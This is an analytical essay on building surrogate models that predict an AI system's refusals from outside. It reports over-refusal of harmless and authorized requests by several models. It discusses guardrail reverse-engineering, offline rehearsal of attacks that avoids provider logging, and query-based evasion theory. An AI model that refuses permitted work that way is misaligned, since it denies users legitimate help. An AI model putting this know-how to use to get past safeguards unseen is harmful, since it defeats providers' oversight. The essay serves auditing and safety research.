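# Whether a Learnable Refusal Boundary Helps Attackers More than Auditors

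## What a refusal boundary is and what it means to copy one

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude answer most requests and decline some. The companies that run them want them to decline requests for help with, say, a weapon or a fraud, and to answer the rest. The refusal boundary is the division between the requests a system declines and the requests it answers. Companies publish rules about what their systems should decline, but the rules do not determine what the systems decline in practice. An outsider can learn something about a system's actual boundary by sending it requests, noting which ones it declines, and training a second model to predict whether it would decline others. The second model is called a surrogate, and the system it imitates is called the target.

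Attackers and auditors can both use a surrogate. An attacker wants the target to answer a harmful request that its developer meant it to refuse. An auditor is an outsider who measures the target's refusals in order to hold the developer to account. Both usually have only black-box access, meaning they can send requests and see responses but can't see inside the system. Which of them gains more from a surrogate matters in practice to companies and regulators, but the question is hard to discuss without definitions because people use "the boundary" to mean several different things.

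### How a deployed system comes to refuse

After a language model has learned to produce text, its developer teaches it to refuse by training it further on examples that include harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. The mix of examples strongly affects what the model refuses. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its refusals of such requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, but its refusals on a standard set of 250 safe questions that merely sound dangerous also rose, from 2% to 74%. This over-refusal, the refusal of harmless or legitimate requests, was a side effect of the training examples. In another run, the researchers added harmless questions that were close to harmful ones. On pairs held back for testing,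 refusals of the harmless question fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful one fell from 91.88% to 87.72%.

Many companies add guard classifiers, separate models that screen requests or responses and block those they judge harmful. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, says it uses smaller automated systems of this kind to protect its Fable 5 model against misuse in biology. When one of them fires, the request goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so the user may get a weaker answer instead of an outright refusal. A classifier can also interrupt a response partway through, according to Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*. OpenAI offers developers a moderation model that scores a text between 0 and 1 in each of several categories, such as violence or illicit advice, and gives an overall flag. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for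 their own policy, not as an automatic block, so two products with the same classifier can have different boundaries. It also warns that thresholds may need resetting when it upgrades the underlying model.

The third layer works on accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats as the parts of the company's approach, and says that accounts OpenAI considers higher-risk face a stricter boundary on cybersecurity requests. OpenAI also sets different boundaries for users under 18. The strictest measure is to remove a user's access altogether. *Our commitment to community safety*, an OpenAI statement republished by The AI Brief, mentions disabling an account, banning the same person's other accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones.

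An outsider mostly sees the sum of all this. For a user who still has an account, let *a* be the chance that a classifier blocks the request on arrival, *b* the chance that the model declines a request that got through, and *c* the chance that a filter blocks the answer the model then wrote. The chance of a refusal is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*),

and quite different values of *a*, *b* and *c* give the same total. The split can be surprising. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 test prompts to several commercial models. Classifiers stopped 794 of them on their way to Opus 5, and the model itself declined another 790, so half of what looked like the model's caution came from a different program. On the same prompts Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had no classifier blocks at all. Jordan could tell the layers apart because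 the providers' programming interfaces attach a reason code to a stopped request. The text of the replies would not have been enough.

The target here is the whole system a provider deploys. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) likewise interprets its results from 19 models as measurements of what customers encounter when using a provider's service, not as facts about the model alone.

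### Why the boundary is a probability

The requests "How do shops catch shoplifters?" and "How can I shoplift without getting caught?" share a topic and some words, but their answers serve different purposes. A well-tuned system answers the first and declines the second. OpenAI's moderation guide gives "how to shoplift" as an example of illicit advice. López-Ávila and colleagues built 1,539 such pairs about politics. In one pair, the harmless request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a 2020 refugee policy, and the other asks for a text condemning its enforcement as malicious.

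A refusal boundary is more accurately described as a function *f*(*x*), the probability that the target refuses request *x*, than as a line between requests. Of the two shoplifting questions, *f* should be close to 0 for the one about shop security and close to 1 for the thief's. Where a single verdict is needed, *x* is usually counted as refused if *f*(*x*) is at least one half. But a yes-or-no map would hide the fact that a request with *f*(*x*) = 0.95 still gets an answer one time in twenty, on average.

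The most basic reason for using a probability is that language models pick their words partly at random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, twenty times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts did not get the same verdict every time. Some of those changes were only between a full and a partial refusal, and the model that graded the responses added some noise. Larger commercial systems are also inconsistent. Jordan took harmless prompts that a model had refused once and asked four more times. Under the main scoring rule, between 1.9% and 15% of them, depending on the model, drew both refusals and answers; under a looser rule, 21.8% to 34.5% did. Jordan treats these figures as orders of magnitude.

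Wording can also affect whether a model refuses. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested 300 requests in three phrasings each and found that Claude models behaved consistently across phrasings 87–89% of the time, against 75% for GPT-5.2. Gondil also reports that almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that true ambiguity is rare. That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because three phrasings can only produce a rate of 0, one third, two thirds or 1, which leaves the middle band nearly empty. Larsen's twenty samples per prompt are better evidence for a similar conclusion. In the model Larsen studied most closely, 68% of prompts got the same verdict all twenty times, and the inconsistent verdicts were concentrated mainly in requests for copyrighted text.

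Refusals also depend on the context of the request. Earlier turns in a conversation shift them, as Jordan found, and so does the route by which the request arrives. In one case from *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the web to give a pseudo-scientific claim a reliability score, while the same model version gave a score every time through the API. Refusals can change over time too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to a weaker model, but the same question later got a normal reply. So *f* depends on the account, the interface, the conversation so far and the day, and any measurement of it holds for only one combination of these.

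Finally, the refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal. A system may help with half of a task, or answer a safer question than the one the user asked. Weidener and colleagues gave 141 biology prompts to their 19 models and found an overall refusal rate of 30.2% when they counted only plain and indirect refusals, and 47.3% when they also counted partial help and empty replies. An auditor and a company who have not agreed on the definition could argue about this 17-point gap even if they agreed on what every model did.

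Someone with access to the model's internals can calculate part of *f* directly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the formula *P*(refuse | *x*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *x*), where the sum runs over a fixed list of refusal phrases *y* and each term is the model's own probability of producing that phrase. The result leaves out the guard classifiers and depends on the list, which can mislead. Jordan found that matching opening phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while graders who read the replies put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with an apology and then answers. An outsider has to estimate *f* by making the request *n* times and taking the fraction refused. The standard error of that estimate is √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*), which for a request refused half the time is 0.11 after 20 attempts and 0.05 after 100. Contested requests therefore take more attempts to measure to a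 given precision than clear ones.

### Four things that go by the same name

López-Ávila and colleagues formalize the written policy by letting *H* be the set of requests the deployer wants refused and setting *T*(*x*) = 1 if *x* belongs to *H* and 0 otherwise. *T* is sharp, while the boundary the system learned, *f*, is smoother and spills over the edges of *H*. Neither is necessarily the right boundary, and reasonable people differ about where that lies. López-Ávila and colleagues call the line between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information "a normative deployment choice, not objective ground truth", which is why they want such policies to be transparent and accountable. The surrogate's output, *f̂*(*x*), estimates *f*. It carries no direct information about *T* or about what is right, so a predicted refusal is not evidence that anyone at the company intended one.

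Most of the disputes in this area are about a gap between two of these.

| Gap | Example | Who cares |
|---|---|---|
| The system refuses what the policy allows | The shop-security question gets a refusal | The auditor |
| The system answers what the policy forbids | The thief's question gets an answer | The attacker, who needs one case; the auditor, who wants to know how often |
| The policy differs from what would be right | A rule blocks a legitimate line of research | The auditor and the public |
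| The surrogate differs from the system | The surrogate predicts a refusal and the target answers | Both, as an error in their instrument |

The first two gaps can be large in the same product. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested models that act through software tools, where the evidence about whether an action is permitted may appear only partway through a task. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorized actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorized tasks that looked risky. The high block rate would give an attacker little encouragement. Some of the failures on authorized tasks were due to ordinary incompetence rather than over-refusal, but an auditor would still have plenty to investigate.

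### What a surrogate copies

A surrogate learns from pairs of requests and verdicts and returns a number, so it cannot write the answer that the target withheld. In distillation, by contrast, someone trains a model on another model's answers to acquire its abilities. Anthropic runs a classifier specifically against distillation. Someone who has copied only the target's refusals still has to get an answer out of the target, but would no longer need the target if they had copied its dangerous abilities.

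A surrogate is usually scored by agreement, the share of requests from a stated set on which it and the target give the same verdict. The score depends heavily on which requests are in the set. If a target refuses 3 in 100 everyday requests, a surrogate that always predicts "answer" reaches 97% agreement without learning anything about which requests the target refuses. Randomness in the target's responses also limits agreement. Even if a surrogate computed *f* exactly, its best prediction for a request with *f*(*x*) = 0.7 would match a single response only 70% of the time. For one of Larsen's models, a single response matched the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the time across all settings, and 90.3% at the highest temperature. Both the choice of requests and this randomness affect how to interpret the published accuracies discussed in later sections.

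Reconstruction means learning the whole refusal boundary, or a close approximation of it, with the aim of high agreement with the target over a broad set of requests. Evasion is a much smaller task because it requires finding only one harmful request that the target answers. A person can do this while knowing almost nothing about the rest of the boundary.

### Reconnaissance or transparency

People who worry about surrogates expect attackers to use them to rehearse attacks. A company can monitor the requests that reach its servers, charge for them, and ban the accounts that send them. Anthropic, for example, charges for some refused requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A company can do none of this when the surrogate runs on the attacker's own computer, where rehearsal is free and leaves no trace with the company. The worry depends on transfer, meaning that a weakness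 found in the surrogate is also present in the target. If transfer is good, an attacker can use the surrogate to search for the target's weaknesses with less risk of being noticed.

On the other view, a surrogate supplies transparency that companies do not. Weidener and colleagues point out that no shared evidence base existed for comparing how models refuse legitimate biological research. Anthropic does not publish a model-by-model account of where its default routing sends refused requests. The most readily cited case is from June 2026, when Fable 5 had a safeguard that made it less effective on requests about developing advanced language models, without notifying the user. Willison noted that Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. After an outcry, the company apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make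 the safeguard visible. The episode supports the complaint about transparency better than it supports using a surrogate as the remedy. Criticism of a published document forced the change, and a surrogate trained on refusals could easily have missed the safeguard because it only made answers worse.

Both positions credit the surrogate with things that its owner might have managed anyway. To see what it really changes, the title question has to be split into three:

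1. What can each side do without a surrogate, simply by sending requests and reading the replies?
2. What does the surrogate add, in the way of findings that direct questioning would not have produced?
3. Where it adds no new findings, what does it save in money, in requests sent, or in the risk of detection?

A surrogate might teach an attacker nothing new and still be useful because it keeps the attacker out of the company's logs. Auditors can often work openly, so secrecy matters less to them, but they also pay for refused requests. Their findings have to be about the target, so if the surrogate predicts that the target would refuse a request, someone still has to send that request to the target to confirm it.

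## How well refusals can be predicted from outside

A surrogate is useful only if an outsider can learn the target's refusals from its replies. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tried this on ChatGPT in the year after its release. They sent it 1,706 prompts and labelled every response by hand. Twenty-one prompts came from a New York Post article that accused ChatGPT of bias, 700 asked about American political figures in a few fixed forms, such as requests for poems praising them, and 985 were questions from Quora, a question-and-answer site. About 400 of the Quora questions were sincere, and the other 600 or so were what Quora calls insincere, meaning the asker wanted to shock, offend or state an opinion.

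Reuter and Schulze then trained two classifiers. The response classifier labels ChatGPT's replies as refusals or non-refusals, and it was right 96.5% of the time. They used it to label ChatGPT's replies to 10,000 more Quora questions, and trained the question classifier on those labels. The question classifier predicts from the question alone whether ChatGPT will refuse, which makes it a surrogate. It was right 75.9% of the time on the 985 hand-labelled Quora questions.

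The surrogate's accuracy of about 76% is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting an answer would have scored 69% with no training. ChatGPT answered 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones, so it answered about 0.4 × 93% + 0.6 × 53% = 69% of the test set. Training added seven points, which removed a little over a fifth of the errors. The BERT surrogate, based on a Google language model then commonly used to classify text, also did only slightly better than two simpler methods that count words and short phrases, which scored 73.9% and 72.2%. Names of controversial people, plural names of groups ("girls", "muslims") and insults such as "stupid" pointed towards a refusal, while "what are" pointed towards an answer. The surrogate had mostly learned which topics ChatGPT tended to refuse, and much less about which questions it would refuse within a topic.

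### Recognising a refusal and predicting one

The two classifiers differ by 20 points because only one of them sees the reply, which shows whether ChatGPT refused. In 2023 ChatGPT wrote its refusals in stock phrases, and "cannot", "sorry" and "AI language model" were among the strongest signs. A surrogate that sees only the question has to reproduce some of the target's assessment of what the question is for, and changing one word can reverse that assessment. ChatGPT refused to tell Reuter and Schulze a joke about women but told them one about men. It also refused a sincere question about how destructive a bomb made from all the world's uranium would be.

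Methods for recognizing refusals mislabel some replies, and a surrogate trained on those labels is also trained on the mistakes. Weidener and colleagues compared a list of refusal phrases with a panel of three AI judges on 150 biology prompts, and the two methods agreed 97.3% of the time. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the phrase list missed. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) studied requests from people who defend computer systems. Its phrase list agreed with the majority of three human readers on only 80% of 200 replies, and it counted too many refusals rather than too few.

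The labels also depend on what counts as a refusal. Reuter and Schulze sorted replies into eight categories before merging them into two. Of the 646 replies labeled as refusals, only 346 rejected the request outright. Another 215 answered a related but more acceptable question, 61 disputed an assumption in the prompt, and 21 gave a disclaimer and then answered. Their surrogate therefore predicted whether ChatGPT would do anything other than comply straightforwardly. An auditor might want that prediction, but an attacker would care a good deal whether the reply was a rejection or a disclaimer followed by an answer.

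### A cheap copy and how its makers scored it

A more recent result looks far stronger. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that a surrogate model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, imitated the safeguards of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with a "rule matching rate" above 0.92, for less than $85 in fees. That rate could easily be read as more than 92% agreement on what to refuse.

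But the rule matching rate comes from a multiple-choice test of values across nine philosophical and ethical dimensions, so it does not measure agreement on refusals. Two models can pick the same options on the test and still refuse different requests. Developers also train most assistants towards broadly similar values, so the small model might have scored well before it was trained on ChatGPT's replies. The 0.92 can't count as evidence of copying until it is compared with the model's score before that training.

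The study's harmfulness scores are more relevant, and they show a weaker match between the surrogates and the originals. Yao and colleagues tested the systems with prompts that people had written to get round safeguards, and scored the replies with Llama Guard, Meta's guard classifier. ChatGPT averaged 0.025 and its surrogate 0.201, about eight times as high. The surrogate did beat the rival copying methods in the study, so it had learned something, but a copy whose replies are this much more harmful has not captured the original's refusal boundary. The gaps were also wide for the other two systems, DeepSeek (0.114 against 0.277) and Qwen3 (0.054 against 0.294).

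The result changed again with a different judge and a different set of prompts. When GPT-4o scored replies to a collection of prompt injections (text that tries to override a system's instructions), ChatGPT averaged 0.528 and the surrogate 0.470, so the surrogate appeared safer than ChatGPT. Comparing averages is a weak test because two systems that each refuse half of a set of requests have the same refusal rate even if they never refuse the same request.

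The $85 figure depends on a comparison of this kind. Yao and colleagues define "learning progress" as

(*target's score* − *untrained model's score*) / (*surrogate's score* − *untrained model's score*),

and report that it reached 1.0 for ChatGPT within the budget. A value of 1.0 means that two averages coincide. As printed, the formula also runs the wrong way: a surrogate that had barely moved from its starting point would have a tiny denominator and therefore an enormous score.

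The study reports accuracies of 84% to 90%, but these are for sorting prompts into benign and malicious according to the datasets' labels. It did not measure how often the surrogate agrees with the target on individual requests. If ChatGPT answers a malicious prompt, a faithful surrogate should predict an answer, but that prediction would be marked wrong in this test. The section on "transferability" examines whether a surrogate trained on one collection of prompts can sort another, which it does with 80% to 87% accuracy. Yao and colleagues argue that a copied guardrail would make later attacks easier, but they did not test any attack with the surrogate, so the study has no evidence on whether attacks transfer from the surrogate to the target, which is what worries companies. It does show that a small budget is enough to produce a model that behaves noticeably more cautiously than the alternatives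 they tried.

Cheap copying can also fail to reproduce a model's refusals. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) copied a medical model's abilities for about $12. The copy gave unsafe replies to 86% of harmful test prompts, compared with 66% for the original.

### Asking the model to predict itself

An outsider could also ask a system what it will refuse. In April 2026, Gondil tested how well this works with 300 requests on ten topics, from drugs to fraud, at five levels of harm, from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Gondil asked a model whether it would refuse each request, then put the request to the same model in a new conversation and compared the prediction with the result. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, split by how often the model refused the request across its different wordings.

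| How often the model refused | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 93.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| 0–20% | 93.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 68.7 |
| 20–40% | 75.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| 60–80% | 75.0 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| 80–100% | 100 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 98.9 |

The overall figures are far above the 76% of 2023, but the two middle rows are the ones that test knowledge of the boundary. They cover the requests for which rewording changed the verdict. Each request had three wordings, so always guessing its more common verdict would be right about two thirds of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 66.0% and 69.1%, about as well as that guess, and the Claude models did somewhat better.

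Mistakes peaked at harm level 4, "likely harmful", rather than at level 3, which Gondil labelled borderline. Sonnet 4 was wrong about 20.7% of level 4 requests and 9.0% of level 3 requests. The models refused 57% of level 4 requests but only 0.3% of level 3 requests, so the actual boundary between answering and refusing fell within level 4. At level 3, always predicting an answer would have been almost perfect. Sonnet 4 did worse than that because it expected to refuse requests that it then answered. Over the whole test, it made 60 mistakes of that kind and only 3 of the opposite kind. Anyone building a test set of borderline requests would have to find them by experiment, since a researcher's own sense of what is borderline can be off by a whole level.

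Gondil also uses a measure from psychology that separates two sources of error. Let *H* be the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and *F* the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. Guessing gives a *d*′ of 0, and a predictor with 90% hits and 10% false alarms gets about 2.6. Llama had the lowest accuracy of the four models but a *d*′ of 3.29, close to the best. It could tell the two kinds of request apart, but it predicted refusal far too readily. In a surrogate this is the less serious fault, because its owner can correct it by moving the threshold. A low *d*′ is harder to fix, and for GPT-5.2 it fell from 1.78 on requests that it consistently answered to 0.51 on those that it mostly answered.

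Accuracy also depends on how refusal is defined. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped from 88.9% to 56.8%, because the model often declines one part of a request and helps with another.

It is unclear whether a model has any special insight into its own refusals. Jordan needed questions that Opus 5 would sometimes refuse, all asking for a negative opinion about some class of institution, such as airlines or funeral providers. When Opus 5 wrote questions that it expected to find hard, it refused 22.5% of them at least once in four tries. When a different model wrote new questions after seeing examples that Opus 5 had declined and answered, the figure was 70%. It fell to 22.8% when Jordan forced the other model to vary its subjects and accusations more widely. So a handful of examples taught the other model a pattern that held for similar questions, but not much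 about the rest of the boundary.

Most of these studies of behaviour other than refusal also suggest that models have little or no advantage over outsiders in predicting themselves. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small open models each learned to predict their own behaviour and each other's from the same data, and neither was better at predicting itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that when models could read a record of their past behaviour, their predictions about themselves correlated only weakly with what they did (0.19). Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outsider, reached 0.28. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help people or programs predict its behaviour more than another model's explanations do, even when the other model is stronger. Models may therefore have some private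 knowledge of themselves, but a good record of past verdicts seems to be more useful for prediction. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a surrogate, because an outsider can collect such a record.

### Where the errors fall

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how well a surrogate predicts refusals near the boundary. Suppose a surrogate agrees with its target on 95 of 100 ordinary requests. If 90 of the requests are easy to predict, like a recipe or a plainly criminal demand, and all 5 errors fall among the 10 nearest the boundary, the surrogate is right on only half of those 10, which is no better than random guessing.

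If a surrogate wrongly predicts whether a model will refuse for a share *e* of all requests, and every error falls in a share *b* of requests near the boundary, then its accuracy on those requests is 1 − *e*/*b*. With *e* at 5%, that accuracy is one half if *b* is 10% and about one sixth if *b* is 6%, although overall agreement is 95% in both cases.

The example exaggerates only somewhat. Gondil counted 75 of the 300 requests as boundary cases for GPT-5.2. Given the error rates in the table, these produced about three quarters of the wrong predictions. The overall accuracy was as high as 88.9% mainly because most of the requests were easy, and a larger share of easy requests would have raised it further.

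Accuracy on ambiguous cases matters more for a surrogate that predicts refusals than for most classifiers. A spam filter can fail on the few ambiguous messages and still be good, because its owner wants it for the bulk of the mail. Hardly anybody needs a model to predict that ChatGPT will help with a recipe; people want a surrogate for requests whose outcome they can't already predict. A published agreement figure on everyday requests is very weak evidence of how well a surrogate handles those. It would be more useful to measure agreement on requests close to the boundary, on both sides of it, and compare it with the score from always guessing the same outcome on those requests.

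### How far randomness limits a surrogate

Part of the error near the boundary is unavoidable, because even a surrogate that matched *f*(*x*) exactly would sometimes mispredict a single reply. Over a set of requests, this unavoidable error is the average of the smaller of *f*(*x*) and 1 − *f*(*x*) for each request.

An outsider does not know *f*, but can estimate this limit without building a surrogate by sending every request twice and measuring the share *D* of requests whose two verdicts differ. Two independent replies differ with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*). Since the larger of *f* and 1 − *f* is always between one half and one, the unavoidable error lies between *D*/2 and *D*. If a target changes its verdict on 4% of requests from one run to the next, the best possible surrogate would agree with it on between 96% and 98% of requests.

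Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick its most probable next word, but its refusals can still vary between runs. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), verdicts changed between runs for 1.0% to 4.3% of cases at this setting, even with the same prompts. The hardware processes many requests together, and the mix affects the order in which it adds numbers. This can change a word early in a reply, which can then change the rest. Commercial systems can vary much more on particular requests. At temperature zero, GPT-5.1 Chat refused to score the pseudo-scientific claim in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* in 6 of 20 runs, and in 3 of 20 in a later round.

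Larsen offers the most detailed figures, though only for small open models. At temperature zero, a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the most common verdict 98.7% of the time, so most of the mismatch at higher temperatures comes from deliberate randomness. Larsen uses three labels (refusal, partial answer and full answer), which makes the target look less predictable than it would be for a surrogate that predicts only yes or no. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once in twenty tries. That average fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, and to 17.8% when Larsen counted them as compliance.

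The limit also depends on the subject. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies got the same label. By that standard, 89.3% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. A surrogate could in principle predict refusals about self-harm almost perfectly, but not refusals about copyright. Instability could also be partly predicted from simple features such as the prompt's length and its number of alarming words. Given one stable and one unstable prompt, a classifier based on these features would pick out the unstable one 73% of the time. A surrogate's builder could use this to flag less reliable predictions.

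ChatGPT's randomness does not explain the surrogate's score of 76%. Reuter and Schulze doubted that they had reached the highest accuracy this randomness allows, and later measurements on other models suggest that they were right. A better surrogate, trained on more and cleaner data, could probably have avoided most of the errors. I would read the evidence differently if commercial systems sometimes refused and sometimes answered a third of all requests, but the inconsistent requests seem to be a minority, and they cluster near the boundary.

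### What an update does to a surrogate

A surrogate describes the version of a model its builder queried, and companies replace their models every few months. Weidener and colleagues gave the same 141 biology prompts to three successive versions of Claude Opus, five times each. The majority verdict did not change on any prompt between versions 4.5 and 4.6. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered, and answered none that 4.6 had refused.

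A perfect surrogate of version 4.6 would therefore have dropped from 100% agreement to 84% with this update. Of the 23 new refusals, 21 were among the 47 prompts about ordinary human proteins, where agreement would have dropped to 55%. The surrogate would still have agreed on every prompt about the most dangerous organisms and toxins, which all versions refused. An auditor studying over-refusal would have lost most of the surrogate's value, with no warning from the previous update, which changed nothing.

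Some evidence suggests more continuity than this. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal behaviour varies less between generations of one model family than between families. On a set of statements about demographic groups, for example, over-refusal rose only from 6.62% in Llama 2 7B to 8.61% in Llama 3.1 8B. But these are again overall rates, and two versions with similar rates can refuse different requests. The finding is therefore a better reason to reuse an old surrogate as a starting point for a new one than to trust the old one's individual predictions.

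Another company's model is usually a worse starting point for predicting refusals. *DeflectBench* (2026) measured how often four models refused requests for misleading arguments. The rates for individual requests correlated at 0.68 between the Claude and GPT models, and at less than 0.13 in absolute value for every other pair. The low correlations are partly an artefact, since two of the models almost never refused and their rates therefore varied little. Weidener and colleagues found a clearer mismatch in biology, where DeepSeek R1's refusals correlated negatively with those of all four Claude models. R1 mostly refused requests for scripts, while the Claude models refused requests for protein design.

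A model can change while its product name stays the same. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured how often models try to persuade people of harmful things, and during that work Google twice changed the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro behind its interface. In some categories, such as physical violence, the latest version made such attempts about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones. A surrogate trained on the March 2025 preview would still have had the right product name that summer, but it would have described a version that Google had already withdrawn.

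## Why finding one gap and measuring a rate are different problems

A surrogate that does well on easy requests and badly near the boundary may be useful or useless, depending on what its owner wants to know. An attacker wants one harmful request that the target answers. An auditor usually wants a refusal rate, which is an average over many requests:

*p* = Σ *w*(*x*) *f*(*x*),

where *f*(*x*) is again the probability that the target refuses request *x*, and *w*(*x*) is the share of that request in the population the auditor cares about. These two aims can come apart completely. A system that refuses 99.99% of harmful requests still answers one in 10,000, and a system that needlessly refuses half of all medical questions may offer an attacker nothing.

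Even people who measure attacks confuse the two. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish red teaming (attacking a system to test it) that yields an "existence proof" from red teaming that yields a measurement. They discuss a published comparison in which a new technique succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts and an older one on 31%. For the 89% figure, a prompt effectively counted as a success if any of 392 replies was harmful, while the 31% figure allowed only one reply per prompt. If each reply to a prompt has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The two figures therefore measure different things, and the gap between them is little evidence of which technique is better.

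Neither the attacker nor the auditor needs to reconstruct the boundary. Evasion theory shows how much less the attacker needs, and sampling theory does the same for the auditor.

### Evasion without a map

The theory of evasion began with spam filters. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, imagined a spammer who can send any message to a filter and see whether it gets through. The spammer has an ideal message *x*ᴬ, which the filter blocks, and every change to it makes the sales pitch worse. Lowd and Meek describe the damage with a cost function,

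*a*(*x*) = Σ *aᵢ* |*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*ᴬ|,

where *xᵢ* records feature *i* of the message, such as whether a certain word appears, and *aᵢ* is the price of changing it. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest value of *a*(*x*) among all messages that the filter lets through. The spammer succeeds by finding a message that gets through and costs no more than some fixed multiple of that minimum. This differs from ordinary machine learning in two ways that matter here. The spammer does not have to learn the whole boundary, and the theory assumes no distribution from which messages come.

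Lowd and Meek studied linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and block a message if the total passes a threshold. They proved that when the features are continuous, an attacker can get within any chosen percentage of the smallest change needed to get a message past the classifier. The number of queries this takes grows polynomially with the number of features, not exponentially. The attacker does this by approximately learning the weights, so in this case evading the classifier also involves approximately reconstructing it.

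The two problems differ in difficulty when each feature is simply present or absent. Even deciding whether a given feature ever affects the verdict is then NP-complete, so no known method solves it in polynomial time in every case. Yet if all changes count equally, an attacker can still find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using polynomially many queries. In a trial on two spam filters, Lowd and Meek usually came within 17% of that minimum. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the vocabulary, and roughly a sixth to a quarter of the runs never got started.

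In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the theory to a much larger family of classifiers, requiring only that either the blocked set or the permitted set be convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. With the same kind of cost function, they proved that an attacker can come as close as desired to the minimal cost with polynomially many queries. Suppose there are 1,000 features, the blocked set is convex, and the attacker initially knows the minimal cost only to within a factor of 1,000 and wants to get within 10% of it. By their formulas, the worst case takes at least 1,000 queries and at most about 14,000.

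Reconstructing an arbitrary convex boundary, by contrast, can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. Evasion is easier because the attacker can leave most of the boundary unknown. A vast number of boundaries may still fit all the answers so far, but the attacker can stop after finding one message that all of them would let through and that is close enough to the one the attacker wants to send.

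Evasion is not always easy, however. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that permits only two messages. A spammer who knows the expensive one can find the cheap one only by luck or by trying an exponential number of possibilities. Nelson and colleagues also show that the choice of distance matters. If the blocked set is convex and cost is ordinary straight-line distance, getting within a factor *r* of the minimal cost among *D* features can take at least

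(*r*² / (*r*² − 1))^((*D* − 2)/2)

queries. For *r* = 2, that is about 1.3 million queries with 100 features and more than 2 trillion with 200.

The exponential bound on reconstruction covers every possible convex region, including shapes that no company could have taught a classifier from data. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a rule from a certain family, an outsider who knows the family can efficiently learn a close copy from the rule's verdicts. Their guarantee holds only for requests from the same distribution as the training examples. A copy can therefore be learned efficiently and be accurate on average, but still be unreliable where the distribution rarely reaches, which is where an attacker is likely to look.

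### Which assumptions fail for language

Most of the assumptions behind these theorems don't hold for a chatbot's refusals. The most basic is the cost function. A spammer can roughly count altered words, but there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two requests to a chatbot. Changing one word can determine whether the chatbot refuses, as with the jokes about women and men, and two requests with no words in common can ask for the same thing. An attacker mainly cares whether the answer would still be useful, and nobody can calculate that from the wording of the request.

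Without a distance or some other geometry, convexity has no clear meaning either. If the refused region were convex, anything "between" two refused requests would also be refused, but it's hard to say what lies halfway between a question about shoplifting and a question about forging a passport. A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers, for which "halfway" is well defined. But an outsider can't send the model an arbitrary list of numbers, and nobody has shown that the refused region is convex in that space. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge a similar obstacle for spam, where the attacker has to send real emails and may not know which features the filter uses.

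The theorems also assume a fixed classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same input. Lowd and Meek left noisy and frequently retrained filters as open questions, and deployed chatbots are both. Randomness makes each refusal less informative to the attacker, because one refusal no longer proves that a request lies on the refused side. But it can also help the attacker, because a request that the target refuses 95% of the time has a 40% chance of getting at least one answer in ten independent tries.

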